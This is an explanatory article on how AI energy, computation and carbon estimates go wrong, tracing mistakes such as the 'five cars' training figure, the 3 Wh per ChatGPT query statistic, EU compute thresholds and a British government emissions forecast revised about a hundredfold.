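Mixing up time periods can change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. Confusing a monthly total with a yearly one changes it by a factor of 12, and confusing a daily total with a yearly one changes it by a factor of 365.

Mixing time periods can produce a wrong figure that may still look plausible. Suppose a chatbot answers a billion prompts a day at 0.3 Wh each, using about 110 gigawatt-hours a year. Dividing the annual electricity use by the daily number of prompts gives 110 Wh per prompt, which is less than the 140 Wh that the Washington Post assumed for a single email in 2024. Writing the period beside each number exposes the mistake.

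Comparing a one-year amount with a ten-year total as if they covered the same period produces an error of about a factor of ten if the yearly amounts are steady. *UK Government Underestimates AI Data Center Carbon Emissions by Over 100-Fold* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, made this error by comparing a one-year British estimate with a ten-year total as if both covered the decade.

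Each of Britain's carbon budgets limits the country's emissions over five years, so dividing a data centre's annual emissions by a whole budget understates its share by a factor of five. The correct calculation divides five years of the data centre's emissions by the whole budget, or one year's emissions by a fifth of the budget.

Down and Bharadia (2026), in *Google developers significantly misstate carbon emissions of proposed UK datacentres*, reported for the Guardian that developers working for Google had misstated in planning applications the share of the UK's total emissions that two proposed AI data centres would produce. Such a share can be wrong because the data centre's emissions and the national total cover different periods, or because the estimate of the data centre's own emissions is wrong.

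Foxglove (2025), a campaign group that compiled developers' estimates for proposed data centres in England, believes that some are one or two orders of magnitude too low compared with similar sites. One entry in its list is a 1,100-megawatt data centre at Cambois, in the north-east of England, for which the developer estimated 184,160 tonnes a year. At full load, and at the 218 grams per kilowatt-hour that Garland and Heneghan give for British electricity, its emissions would be much higher:

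1,100 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.218 tonnes per MWh = 2.1 million tonnes a year

This is 11 times the developer's figure, which could still be correct because the site may run below full load and the British grid may become cleaner. At half load, the ratio would be 5.7. Comparing the developer's annual figure with a five-year carbon budget would lower the site's apparent share by another factor of five. That share would then be 29 times lower than the half-load estimate gives over matching periods, although each factor is below ten.

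## How do errors arise in counting computation, and what do they do to training estimates?

Outsiders estimating how much electricity a model's training used often start with the number of FLOP the training required. Governments use the same number to decide which models to regulate, so a mistake in it can affect a developer's legal duties as well as a carbon estimate.

One way to estimate the computation starts from the model:

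computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens

To the two FLOP per parameter that a model needs for each token, training adds about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The alternative starts from the hardware:

computation = chips × seconds × maximum speed × utilisation

OpenAI reported that training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. By the six-times rule, that corresponds to about 300 billion tokens. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, turned this total into energy. Most of them worked at Google, but OpenAI gave them measurements from its own training run. Each Nvidia V100 chip achieved 24.6 trillion FLOP/s, or 20% of its maximum, and drew 330 watts, including its share of the server. The data centre's PUE was 1.10. With 10,000 chips:

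time = 3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (10,000 × 24.6 trillion) = 1.28 million seconds, or 354.6 hours

energy = 10,000 × 354.6 hours × 330 watts × 1.10 = 1,287 MWh

The number of chips is a guess, but it does not affect the energy, since half as many chips would take twice as long.

The energy per operation varies widely between chips. In the same paper's data, 10¹⁸ FLOP took about 20 kWh on Nvidia's older P100 chips in an average US data centre, and 1.8 kWh on Google's TPU v3 chips. Applying either rate to the other hardware would give an elevenfold error. Energy per operation also depends on the type of work, because, as Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) note in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, fetching a number from a chip's main memory takes about 6,000 times as much energy as one 16-bit operation. Machine learning accounted for 70 to 80% of Google's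 FLOP but less than 15% of its energy.

### Common mistakes and their size

| Mistake | Size of the error |
|---|---|
| confusing FLOP with FLOP/s | 86,400 over a day, 31.5 million over a year |
| counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation instead of two | 2 |
| treating a chip's maximum speed as its actual speed | about 1.6 to 5 |
| using the speed advertised for sparse data | 2 |
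| using a chip's 8-bit speed for 16-bit work | 2 |
| using an H100's 8-bit speed for 64-bit work | about 30 |
| counting parameters that a model does not use for each token | 12 for Google's GLaM, 1,000 for its Switch Transformer |
| counting a training text once when the model read it 164 times | 164 |

Most of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. The six-times rule counts each multiplication and addition together as two operations, as chip makers do, but some research papers count them as one.

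Multiplying chip-hours by the largest number on a chip's data sheet can make an estimate of training computation ten times too high. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion FLOP/s for its H100 with 8-bit numbers and sparse data, which contain many zeros. Nvidia's recent chips can skip half of the multiplications if the zeros follow a set pattern, so the advertised speed is doubled, but ordinary training does not benefit. Storing each number in 16 bits instead of 8 also halves the speed. With 16-bit numbers and ordinary data, the H100's maximum is therefore 989 trillion FLOP/s, and at 40% utilisation it achieves 396 trillion. Sparsity and precision each contribute a factor of 2 to the error, and utilisation contributes a factor of 2.5.

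Overstating a chip's speed can make an estimate too high or too low. An analyst who knows how long GPT-3's chips ran and assumes they worked at full speed will overestimate the computation by a factor of five. If she knows the computation and wants the energy, the same assumption makes her underestimate the training time, and she gets about 250 MWh instead of 1,287 MWh.

Using the total number of parameters overstates the computation for mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. GLaM activates about 8% and the Switch Transformer 0.1%. Errors also arise when a developer repeats its training data and an estimate counts the data only once. One model in the European Commission's worked examples was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the formula should use 10 trillion tokens.

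### Five cars

The most famous overestimate of training emissions came from a misunderstanding about the work the chips had done. Google's researchers had written a program that tried thousands of model designs and kept the best, a method called neural architecture search. The program found a more efficient version of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that this search had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, about five times what an average car emits in its lifetime, including fuel.

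Google had reported that the search took 979 million training steps. Strubell and her co-authors knew that the large version of the original Transformer had needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight P100 chips, so they calculated:

979 million ÷ 300,000 × 84 hours = 274,120 hours

274,120 hours × 1.515 kilowatts × 1.58 (PUE) = 656,000 kWh

At the US average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, this gives the published figure.

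Patterson and colleagues, who included the researchers behind the search, put the real emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. The table shows how much each cause contributed to the difference.

| Assumption in the 2019 estimate | What Google did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| large Transformer | tested designs at the size of the small one | × 2.3 |
| 32,768 tokens in each step | used 4,096 | × 8 |
| P100 chips | used its own TPU v2 chips | × 3.3 |
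| average data centre, PUE 1.58 | used a data centre with a PUE of 1.10 | × 1.4 |
| Combined | | × 88 |

The carbon intensity of the electricity was almost the same in both calculations.

The assumptions about model size and tokens were wrong about what Google had run, and together they made the estimate 18.7 times too high. The other two describe a typical organisation's equipment, which Strubell and her co-authors set out to estimate because Google had not published its own energy data. The corrected figure for such an organisation is 15.2 tonnes. Their assumption of 189 watts for each P100 and its share of the server was probably too low. The Google team measured 296 watts when training the large Transformer, a figure that included more of the surrounding equipment.

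The cost table in the 2019 paper contained a clue to the mistake. It lists the search twice, as 274,120 hours on eight P100s and as 32,623 hours on a single TPU v2. The P100 row amounts to 67 times as many chip-hours, but a TPU v2 was only about 3.6 times as fast as a P100 at this work. That leaves a factor of 18.6, almost exactly the size of the mistake. The TPU row was based on the small model that Google had actually used. The emissions estimate used the P100 row because nobody had published the power draw of a TPU.

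Patterson and colleagues concede that the details were scattered through Google's paper and easy to miss. Estimates made afterwards can be much closer when the inputs are right. The researchers tried two public carbon calculators on models whose emissions they knew, and the results ranged from about half to 2.4 times the real figures.

### A search mistaken for a training run

Many readers took the 284 tonnes as the emissions from training one ordinary model. The paper's first table lists the search under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", which encouraged this reading. The row just above gives 192 pounds, or 87 kilograms, for the large Transformer without a search. That figure was reasonable and, if anything, low, because the Google team's measurements imply 1.6 times as much electricity. Luccioni and colleagues, who include Strubell, write that the paper was meant for specialists but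 reached the press through a widely shared tweet of the table.

A developer runs such a search rarely and can use the resulting design many times. Google used this design to train a chatbot called Meena and estimated that this avoided 48.5 tonnes of emissions, 15 times what the search had emitted.

Some researchers made the same mistake as the press. In their 2022 paper, Patterson and colleagues compare the 284 tonnes with the 2.4 kilograms emitted by training the design that the search found, and put the combined error at a factor of 120,000. The ratio breaks down as follows:

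88 × 250 × 5.4 = about 120,000

The factor of 88 is the overestimate of the search. The search used 250 times as much electricity as the training run, 7.5 MWh against 30 kWh. The remaining factor of 5.4 comes from the carbon accounting. The training figure is for a data centre in Iowa and is lowered to account for clean electricity Google bought there, while the search ran in Georgia on electricity with more than five times the carbon intensity.

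Without the credit for Google's electricity contracts, the training run emitted 14.3 kilograms and the error is a factor of about 20,000. Comparing electricity use alone gives a factor of 22,000. These two factors measure the mistake better because they exclude the effect of the contracts, which is unrelated to confusing a search with a training run.

### Models that now exceed the five cars

Luccioni and colleagues point out that training recent large language models has often emitted more than 284 tonnes. The table converts their figures and the two estimates for the search at 57 tonnes per car, the rate the 2019 paper used.

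| Training | Electricity | Carbon dioxide | Car lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's search, 2019 estimate | 656 MWh | 284 tonnes | 5 |
| Google's search, corrected | 7.5 MWh | 3.2 tonnes | 0.06 |
| OLMo 20M, a very small model | 0.8 MWh | 0.3 tonnes | 0.005 |
| GPT-3 | 1,287 MWh | 552 tonnes | 10 |
| Google's Gemma models | not given | 1,248 tonnes | 22 |
| Meta's Llama 4 Scout | 3,500 MWh | 1,354 tonnes | 24 |
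| Meta's Llama 3 models | not given | 11,390 tonnes | 199 |

The Gemma and Llama 3 figures each cover several models. The largest Llama, with 405 billion parameters, accounts for 8,930 tonnes, or 156 cars. "Five cars" is about 30 times too low for that model and almost a thousand times too high for OLMo 20M. Models differ too much in size for a single figure to represent AI training in general.

The same list of training figures probably contains another tenfold error. It gives 356 MWh and 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide for Meta's Llama 7B, which is 39 grams per kilowatt-hour, while the figures for Llama 4 Scout work out to 387 grams. At 387 grams per kilowatt-hour, 14 tonnes corresponds to 36 MWh, which matches the Llama 7B figure in a table in Meta's original Llama paper. That table gives 356 MWh for a much larger model, OPT-175B. The error does not affect the range that Luccioni and colleagues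 report, because Llama 7B is at neither end of it.

### ExaFLOPs and gigawatts in a British government document

An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) uses "exaFLOPs" for both total operations and operations per second in the evidence annex to its Compute Roadmap. It counts 165 models released in 2024 above a training threshold of "100,000 exaFLOPs", which is a total of 10²³ FLOP. It also forecasts that private-sector demand will reach 6.1 gigawatts "or 12,000 exaFLOPs" by 2030, which can only be a figure per second.

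If British companies will need 12,000 exaFLOP/s and training one large model takes 100,000 exaFLOP, someone who read both figures as totals would conclude that the companies will need about an eighth of the computation that goes into the model. But the first figure is a rate, and chips running at that rate would complete 100,000 exaFLOP in a little over eight seconds.

The speed also looks like an advertised maximum, and real work would be slower. Elsewhere the annex assumes one kilowatt per chip, so 6.1 gigawatts would run 6.1 million chips at about 1,970 trillion FLOP/s each. Nvidia advertises almost exactly that speed for an H100 with 8-bit numbers, or with 16-bit numbers and sparse data.

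The annex also gives two figures for the power behind GPT-4. It first gives 10 to 100 megawatts for training such a model. Seven pages later, a comparison of costs between countries uses "1GW for ChatGPT-4", which is 10 to 100 times as much. According to the notes, DSIT added the cost of operating a 1-gigawatt data centre for a year to a training cost of £32 million. The gigawatt is therefore an assumed data centre size, not a measurement of the power used to train GPT-4.

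Nearly all of the annex's "implied training cost" of £9.5 billion for Britain comes from this assumption. At the annex's £9.50 per watt, the total would be £0.98 billion for a 100-megawatt data centre and £0.13 billion for a 10-megawatt one.

### Legal thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives several reasons for regulating by computation. Training computation tends to rise with a model's abilities, developers can estimate it before they start training, and outsiders may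 be able to check it. The study also warns that the link between computation and abilities has weakened as developers find other ways to improve models.

For a model near a threshold, an error of a factor of two is enough to change its legal status. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100 chips for 20 days at 40% utilisation:

10,000 × 1.73 million seconds × 989 trillion × 0.40 = 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Using the speed for sparse data would give 1.4 × 10²⁵, and leaving out utilisation would give 1.7 × 10²⁵, so either mistake would put the model above the threshold. Counting each multiplication and addition pair as one operation instead of two would have the opposite effect. A developer whose training took 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would get 7 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

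The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to use either formula, or any other method, as long as they document their assumptions and believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A reported 9 × 10²⁴ is therefore acceptable if the true figure is between 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.17 × 10²⁵, a range that includes the threshold but is too narrow to cover a factor-of-two error.

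The European Commission's guidelines settle some of the technical questions. Every operation counts equally, whatever its precision, and the six-times formula determines how to count multiplications and additions. The instructions do not mention sparse data, but the worked example for the H100 uses 989 trillion FLOP/s, the chip's speed without sparsity.

Utilisation can still introduce errors. Developers following the guidelines report the "average percentage of GPU utilisation", but common monitoring software uses "GPU utilisation" to mean the share of time a chip is busy. A chip can be busy almost all the time while reaching only 40% of its maximum speed, so a developer who copied the software's figure could report about 2.5 times the actual computation.

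One of the Commission's own examples shows how much depends on this input. It concerns an image generator that took 200,000 hours on A100 chips:

200,000 × 3,600 seconds × 300 trillion × 0.50 = 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP

The result is just above 10²³, the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose if it also has certain abilities. But this assumes 50% utilisation. At the 20% that OpenAI achieved with GPT-3, the total would be 4.3 × 10²².

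Developers also have to decide which work to count. For the 10²⁵ threshold, they must include the computation used to generate private training data, even data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, so counting only the 10 it kept would understate this part of the total by a factor of ten. Developers need not count the computation used to test the finished model, run failed experiments or train a larger model from which the new one learns. Two developers could therefore use the same total computation and correctly report very different figures.

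According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, companies that modify someone else's model may take on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If they cannot find out or estimate the original amount for a model with systemic risk, they use a third of 10²⁵ instead. Any error in the original figure changes the limit for a modification by the same factor.

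### Missing superscripts

Copying text from a web page or PDF can remove the superscript formatting from 10²⁵ and leave "1025". The text of an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons contains the phrase "a third of 1025 FLOP". There is no documented case of a company or regulator acting on such a number, and the mistake is easy to notice because an H100 chip performs 1,025 operations in about a trillionth of a second.

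A wrong exponent can be hard to spot because the number still looks plausible. The Commission's consultation draft proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP for general-purpose models, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The final guidelines raised the threshold to 10²³, so anyone who relies on an article about the draft will use a figure that is ten times too low.

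## How did a remark about search costs become a standard statistic?

The best-known statistic about AI's electricity use is that a ChatGPT prompt uses about 3 Wh, ten times as much as a Google search. Estimates since 2025 put an ordinary text prompt at about 0.3 Wh. Nobody had measured the 3 Wh figure, which came from a 2009 Google blog post, a remark about monetary costs by the chairman of Google's parent company, and a financial analysis of the servers behind ChatGPT.

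### The kettle

In January 2009 the Sunday Times reported that two Google searches produce about as much carbon dioxide as boiling a kettle for a cup of tea. It drew on work by Alex Wissner-Gross, a physicist at Harvard. Computing's *Two Google searches equivalent to boiling a kettle, says scientist* put the amount at about seven grams per search. Wissner-Gross soon objected to the Sunday Times account, according to Electricity Forum's *How much energy does Googling burn?*.

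The much-quoted figure for a search comes from Google's reply to this story. On 11 January Google (2009) quoted the kettle claim, called it "many times too high" and gave its own figures for an average search: 0.0003 kilowatt-hours (0.3 Wh) and 0.2 grams of carbon dioxide. By Google's account, the newspaper's figure was 35 times too high. Google counted the servers' work on the query and earlier work such as building the search index. In the post, Google did not mention cooling or explain how it arrived at the number.

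The exaggerated version may have lasted too. In August 2019 the Sunday Times columnist Rod Liddle wrote that a single search could power a low-energy light bulb for an hour. Full Fact's *How energy intensive is a Google search?* used Google's figure to calculate that a search could power a 10-watt bulb for 108 seconds, so Liddle's claim was 33 times too high. Full Fact could not identify the claim's origin, but it may have been the kettle comparison. At Google's rate of 0.2 grams for 0.3 Wh, seven grams corresponds to 10.5 Wh, which would run the same bulb for about an hour.

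### A remark about money

In February 2023, John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model likely cost ten times more than a keyword search, though fine-tuning would quickly reduce the expense. He called the cost of inference "a couple year problem at worst". The full story, which Inquirer Business (2023) republished as *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem*, is about profits. It attributes the extra cost mainly to expensive chips and mentions electricity as a further expense.

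His ratio became an energy figure that October. Alex de Vries, then a doctoral student at VU Amsterdam, applied it to Google's 2009 number in a four-page commentary in the energy journal Joule:

0.3 Wh × 10 = 3 Wh

de Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, wrote that the remark "suggests" about 3 Wh per interaction. He then compared the result with a calculation based on ChatGPT's servers.

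### The servers behind ChatGPT

The server numbers came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. On 9 February 2023 Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, estimated what ChatGPT cost to run. They assumed 13 million users a day and 15 replies per user, or 195 million replies. From the computation each reply would need, they worked out that OpenAI required 3,617 servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each. De Vries multiplied the servers by their maximum power and divided by the replies:

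3,617 × 6.5 kilowatts × 24 hours = 564 MWh a day

564 MWh ÷ 195 million = 2.9 Wh

He described this as "at most" 2.9 Wh per request, which fits the assumption that every server draws full power all day. Patel and Ahmad assumed the chips were idle half the time. But 2.9 Wh is not a strict upper limit, because the calculation leaves out the building's overhead. A PUE of 1.2 would raise it to 3.5 Wh.

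The weakest input was the length of a reply. Patel and Ahmad assumed an average of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words. In a companion article, SemiAnalysis examined 84 replies from Microsoft's Bing chatbot and found about 350 tokens per reply, including tokens hidden from users. If energy use is proportional to length, a 350-token reply would use only 0.5 Wh. Bing's replies may have been shorter than ChatGPT's, but the firm's own data supported a much lower estimate.

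### Two calculations that agreed

The calculation from Hennessy's remark and the calculation from the servers share no inputs, so they were independent in that narrow sense, but both started from outsiders' estimates of cost. Luccioni and colleagues point out that Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI or with Microsoft, which supplied its computing. The basis for his ratio is unknown. The Reuters story that included his remark also quoted SemiAnalysis, so he may have seen the firm's work, but there is no evidence that he relied on it.

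The ratio of two services' costs equals the ratio of their energy use only if electricity makes up the same share of both costs. Reuters reported Morgan Stanley's estimate that a Google search cost a fifth of a cent, and Patel and Ahmad put a ChatGPT query at 0.36 cents. The table adds the cost of electricity, assuming a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| | Estimated cost | Electricity | Cost of the electricity | Share of the cost |
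|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | 0.2 cents | 0.3 Wh | 0.003 cents | 1.5% |
| ChatGPT query | 0.36 cents | 2.9 Wh | 0.029 cents | 8% |

On these numbers, a ChatGPT query used ten times as much electricity as a search but cost only 1.8 times as much. Applying that cost ratio to Google's 0.3 Wh would have given about 0.5 Wh instead of 3 Wh. The ratio of 1.8 is unreliable, because the two estimates may not cover the same expenses. Patel and Ahmad, who spread all the operating expenses of Google's services over its searches, put a search at 1.06 cents, three times their estimate for a ChatGPT query. The costs behind the 3 Wh and 2.9 Wh figures differ widely, so their agreement looks largely like luck.

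De Vries also cited a measurement of BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, which had used 914 kWh to answer 230,768 requests, or 3.96 Wh each. Epoch AI considers this a poor guide to the energy use of a commercial service, because the researchers who ran BLOOM in 2022 handled few requests and did not batch them.

His chart included a still higher number, 8.9 Wh for a Google search with AI added. Patel and Ahmad had estimated that putting ChatGPT into every search would take 512,821 servers, which would use 80 gigawatt-hours a day at full power. De Vries divided this by 9 billion searches a day. But Patel and Ahmad had sized the servers for 320,000 searches a second, or 27.6 billion a day:

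80 GWh ÷ 9 billion = 8.9 Wh

80 GWh ÷ 27.6 billion = 2.9 Wh

The 8.9 Wh figure is therefore the ChatGPT estimate, tripled by a mismatched denominator. Physics Today's *Will AI's growth create an explosion of energy consumption?* (2024) adapted the chart that April. The caption stated that adding AI would make searches use more than ten times as much electricity, "according to two different analyses". These were probably the SemiAnalysis estimate and a similar one from New Street Research, which put the number of servers at about 400,000.

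### From "at most" to "every request"

The International Energy Agency took up the comparison in January 2024 in *Electricity 2024*, its annual report on the power sector. The passage, reproduced in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024), compares 0.3 Wh for a typical Google search with 2.9 Wh for a ChatGPT request. With 9 billion searches a day, it continues, this "would require almost 10 TWh of additional electricity in a year". That is roughly the total. The addition is smaller:

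total: 2.9 Wh × 9 billion × 365 = 9.5 TWh

addition: (2.9 − 0.3) Wh × 9 billion × 365 = 8.5 TWh

The numbers almost certainly came from de Vries. The next paragraph of the IEA's report gives Nvidia a 95% share of the market for AI servers and puts the electricity used by 100,000 of them at an average of 7.3 TWh a year. De Vries used the same market share and number of servers, and 7.3 is the midpoint of his range of 5.7 to 8.9 TWh. He had written that the servers "could consume up to" those amounts at full capacity, so the IEA turned this upper limit into an average as well.

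In May 2024 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that does research for the electricity industry, included the comparison in the key messages of *Powering Intelligence* (2024), a report on data centres. The report cites only de Vries for both 0.3 and 2.9 Wh, and it keeps the word "estimated" but not "at most". EPRI's press release (2024) dropped "estimated" too. By February 2025 the number had reached AFP's *Generative AI's environmental impact in figures* (2025), a list of facts that the news agency published before an AI summit in Paris.

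| Date | Document | Wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | de Vries | "at most, 2.9 Wh per request" | |
| January 2024 | IEA's *Electricity 2024* | 2.9 Wh as ChatGPT's "average electricity demand" | an upper limit becomes an average |
| May 2024 | EPRI, report | AI queries "are estimated to require" ten times the electricity | one chatbot becomes AI in general |
| May 2024 | EPRI, press release | AI queries "require approximately ten times the electricity" | an estimate becomes a fact |
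| February 2025 | AFP | "Every request" to ChatGPT uses 2.9 Wh | an average becomes every case |

Each change was small enough that a reader who saw only two consecutive versions might miss it, but together the changes removed every sign that the number was a rough guess about one service in early 2023.

EPRI and the IEA also gave different figures for the electricity needed if every Google search used a language model, and neither remarked on the difference. The IEA estimated almost 10 TWh a year, while EPRI quoted 29.2 TWh from the SemiAnalysis server count. The energy per search is the same in both, so the threefold gap comes entirely from the number of searches, which is 9 billion a day in the IEA's estimate and 27.6 billion in the one EPRI quoted.

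EPRI's report contains a much larger error of its own. It gives Google's electricity use in 2021 as 18,300 MWh, but de Vries, whom it cites, gives 18.3 TWh, a thousand times as much. The figures for Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon appear to have the same error. The report's appendix could have exposed the mistake, because it estimates that training GPT-4 took 62,319 MWh, more than three times the figure given for all of Google. The report also presents the total number of operations used to train GPT-3, 3.14 × 10²³, as operations per second. These errors do not affect the 2.9 Wh figure, but they are a reason not to take its appearance in the report as evidence that someone had checked it.

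### One source under several names

News stories usually credited the figure to whichever institution had repeated it last. Gizmodo Australia wrote that "the Agency estimates" 2.9 Wh per prompt, although the IEA had taken the number from elsewhere. AFP also credited the IEA.

Other stories cited several institutions together. The Star's *Power grab* (2024) attributed the tenfold ratio to "recent reports by Goldman Sachs" and EPRI, and added that EPRI's view of future demand echoed the IEA's. In March 2025 Trindade Pereira (2025), writing for Euronews, credited EPRI with the 2.9 Wh and followed it with the IEA's sum of nearly 10 TWh. To a careful reader of these stories, an investment bank, a research institute and an international agency would have appeared to agree. The IEA and EPRI had both used the same commentary and made no estimates of their own, so their agreement was not independent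 confirmation.

### One hundred news articles

Luccioni and colleagues tried to measure how far the claim had spread. They searched Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption" and sorted 100 articles published up to 11 April 2025 by the information each contained.

| Content | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| 3 Wh per query, or ten times a Google search | 53% |
| another precise figure for ChatGPT queries | 22% |
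| only global figures for data centres | 11% |
| other topics, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek | 8% |
| an explicit call for transparency or caution | 5% |

Luccioni and colleagues found that 75% of the articles, those in the first two rows, gave an energy figure without mentioning uncertainty or citing its source. They think the articles in the second row probably also used the 3 Wh figure, converted into comparisons with households or light bulbs, but they do not report tracing each one. Separately, 9% of the articles repeated the five-cars claim about training.

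This is good evidence that the claim was common, but the percentages are rough. The search phrase selects articles about ChatGPT's energy use, so the 53% does not apply to AI coverage as a whole. Google News chooses and ranks its results, and a search on another day or from another country could return different ones. Even a random sample of 100 articles would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either side of the 53%. Many outlets also print the same agency story, so the articles are not independent. The count does not measure how many people read each article.

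The 75% figure for missing sources also needs careful reading. AFP named the IEA and Euronews named EPRI, both in stories published before the cut-off date. If the sample included stories like these, Luccioni and colleagues must have decided that naming an institution that repeated a figure does not count as citing its source. That standard is defensible, but readers might assume that the articles in the 75% named nobody at all.

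### Whether 3 Wh was reasonable in 2023

Epoch AI's calculation for GPT-4o, which gave 0.3 Wh, can be repeated with the older technology that SemiAnalysis assumed: a model with 175 billion parameters, all active, on A100 chips with a maximum speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. The reply length (500 tokens), the utilisation (10%) and the average power draw (70% of the maximum) stay the same, and a PUE of 1.2 covers the building:

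computation = 2 × 175 billion × 500 = 1.75 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

chip time = 1.75 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (312 trillion × 0.10) = 5.6 seconds

energy = 5.6 seconds × 812 watts × 0.70 × 1.2 ÷ 3,600 = 1.1 Wh

By this reckoning, 2.9 Wh was a little under three times too high for early 2023. It would be correct if replies were about 1,400 tokens long, or if utilisation were just below 4%. For some services 3 Wh might have been too low, since Google's reported progress implies that the median Gemini prompt still used about 7.9 Wh in May 2024. Given how little information was public, 3 Wh was a fair guess.

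De Vries also presented it more carefully than most people who repeated it. He used the per-request figures to imagine a worst case for Google, then explained that it was unlikely because Nvidia could not supply the servers quickly and they would cost about $100 billion. He based what he called a "more pragmatic" projection of AI's total electricity use on Nvidia's expected sales. He concluded by warning against both overly optimistic and overly pessimistic expectations.

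The figure became misleading mainly because people kept citing it as current while models and chips improved. Hennessy had expected the cost problem to last a couple of years at worst. Epoch AI published its estimate of 0.3 Wh on 7 February 2025, just under two years after his interview and six days after AFP reported that every request uses 2.9 Wh.

The tenfold ratio is also weak because Google's figure for a search was already 14 years old when de Vries used it. Servers have become more efficient since 2009, which would lower the energy of a search, but Luccioni and colleagues point out that search engines now also use Transformer models, which would raise it. Dividing a 2025 estimate for a prompt by the 2009 figure gives a ratio of about one, which is weak for the same reason.

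### Who still uses it

In April 2026 the IEA calculated in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that running all conventional internet searches as simple AI text queries would take less than 4 TWh a year. Its 2024 report estimated almost 10 TWh for Google's searches alone. Ritchie notes in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that the agency's latest report quotes the companies' figures of 0.24 and 0.34 Wh. At 9 billion searches a day, 4 TWh would still mean 1.2 Wh per query, so the IEA's newer total probably covers many more searches. Joule, which published de Vries's commentary, has since published the much lower estimate by Oviedo and colleagues.

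Older documents remain in circulation. EPRI's web page for *Powering Intelligence* still compares 0.3 Wh for a search with 2.9 Wh for a ChatGPT query.

In August 2026 the Global Footprint Network, which measures humanity's demands on nature, published *Digging Deeper*, a note on the electricity behind its own use of AI. The organisation had asked several chatbots for estimates and doubled the results to allow for training. The note cites de Vries's commentary as evidence that the true amount could be roughly ten times higher, and suggests that the chatbots may be biased towards low numbers. Below this it reprints one chatbot's answer, which explains where the 2.9 Wh came from and advises against using it for an ordinary query today.

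## How did a British government forecast come to be wrong by a factor of about 100?

In July 2025 the British government forecast that AI computing in the country would emit at most 0.142 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035. In April 2026 it replaced this figure with a total of up to 123 million tonnes over ten years. On a yearly basis, the new forecast is roughly a hundred times the old one. The same document's forecast of AI's water use is probably about a thousand times too high, and the government left it unchanged when it made the correction.

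### From publication to correction

The science and technology department, DSIT, made the forecast in its Compute Evidence Annex, which also uses "exaFLOPs" for two different quantities. DSIT (2025) put AI's emissions at 0.025 to 0.142 million tonnes "by 2035". It said this was less than 0.05% of the UK's projected emissions, and equal to the annual emissions of about 5,000 to 23,600 households.

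The consultancy McKinsey had estimated, in gigawatts, how much computing Britain would need. DSIT's environmental model converted this demand into a number of chips and then into electricity use, which it multiplied by rates for carbon, water, materials and land. The annex described these steps but did not give the electricity totals or the carbon rates, so readers could not repeat the calculation.

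On 23 March 2026, the climate news site Carbon Brief challenged the result in *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher* (Gabbatiss, 2026), which calculated what emissions would be if data centres drew some of their power from gas. Tim Squirrell of Foxglove, the campaign group that had compiled developers' emissions estimates, told the site that DSIT's figures were "nonsense". DSIT declined to give Carbon Brief more information about its analysis, then deleted the emissions assessment and posted a notice that it was updating the modelling.

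The department reissued the annex on 20 April.

| | July 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 0.025 to 0.142 million tonnes | 34 to 123 million tonnes |
| Period | "by 2035" | ten years, 2025 to 2035 |
| Share of the UK's projected emissions | below 0.05% | 0.9 to 3.4% |
| Water | 1.1 to 1.9 trillion cubic metres in total by 2035 | 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic metres a year in 2035 |

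In the list of changes to its *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026), DSIT attributes the revision to "new analysis" and adds that it routinely reviews its work. It does not call the first figure an error or explain how it arose. The government declined to comment on the record to the Guardian, whose report the Irish Examiner published as *Climate impact of AI vastly underestimated amid warning over data centres*.

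The new version shows more of the working, including charts of electricity use and carbon intensity in each scenario. The highest of the four scenarios combines the most computing with a grid that cleans up too slowly for Britain to reach net zero by 2050. The lowest combines the least computing with a grid that follows a path set out by the Climate Change Committee, the government's official adviser.

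DSIT also changed its account of who did the work. According to the first version, it had commissioned the consultancy Cambridge Econometrics to assess the environmental impacts. According to the second, the firm had lent DSIT a member of staff to support the department's own assessment, and DSIT kept overall responsibility for the results.

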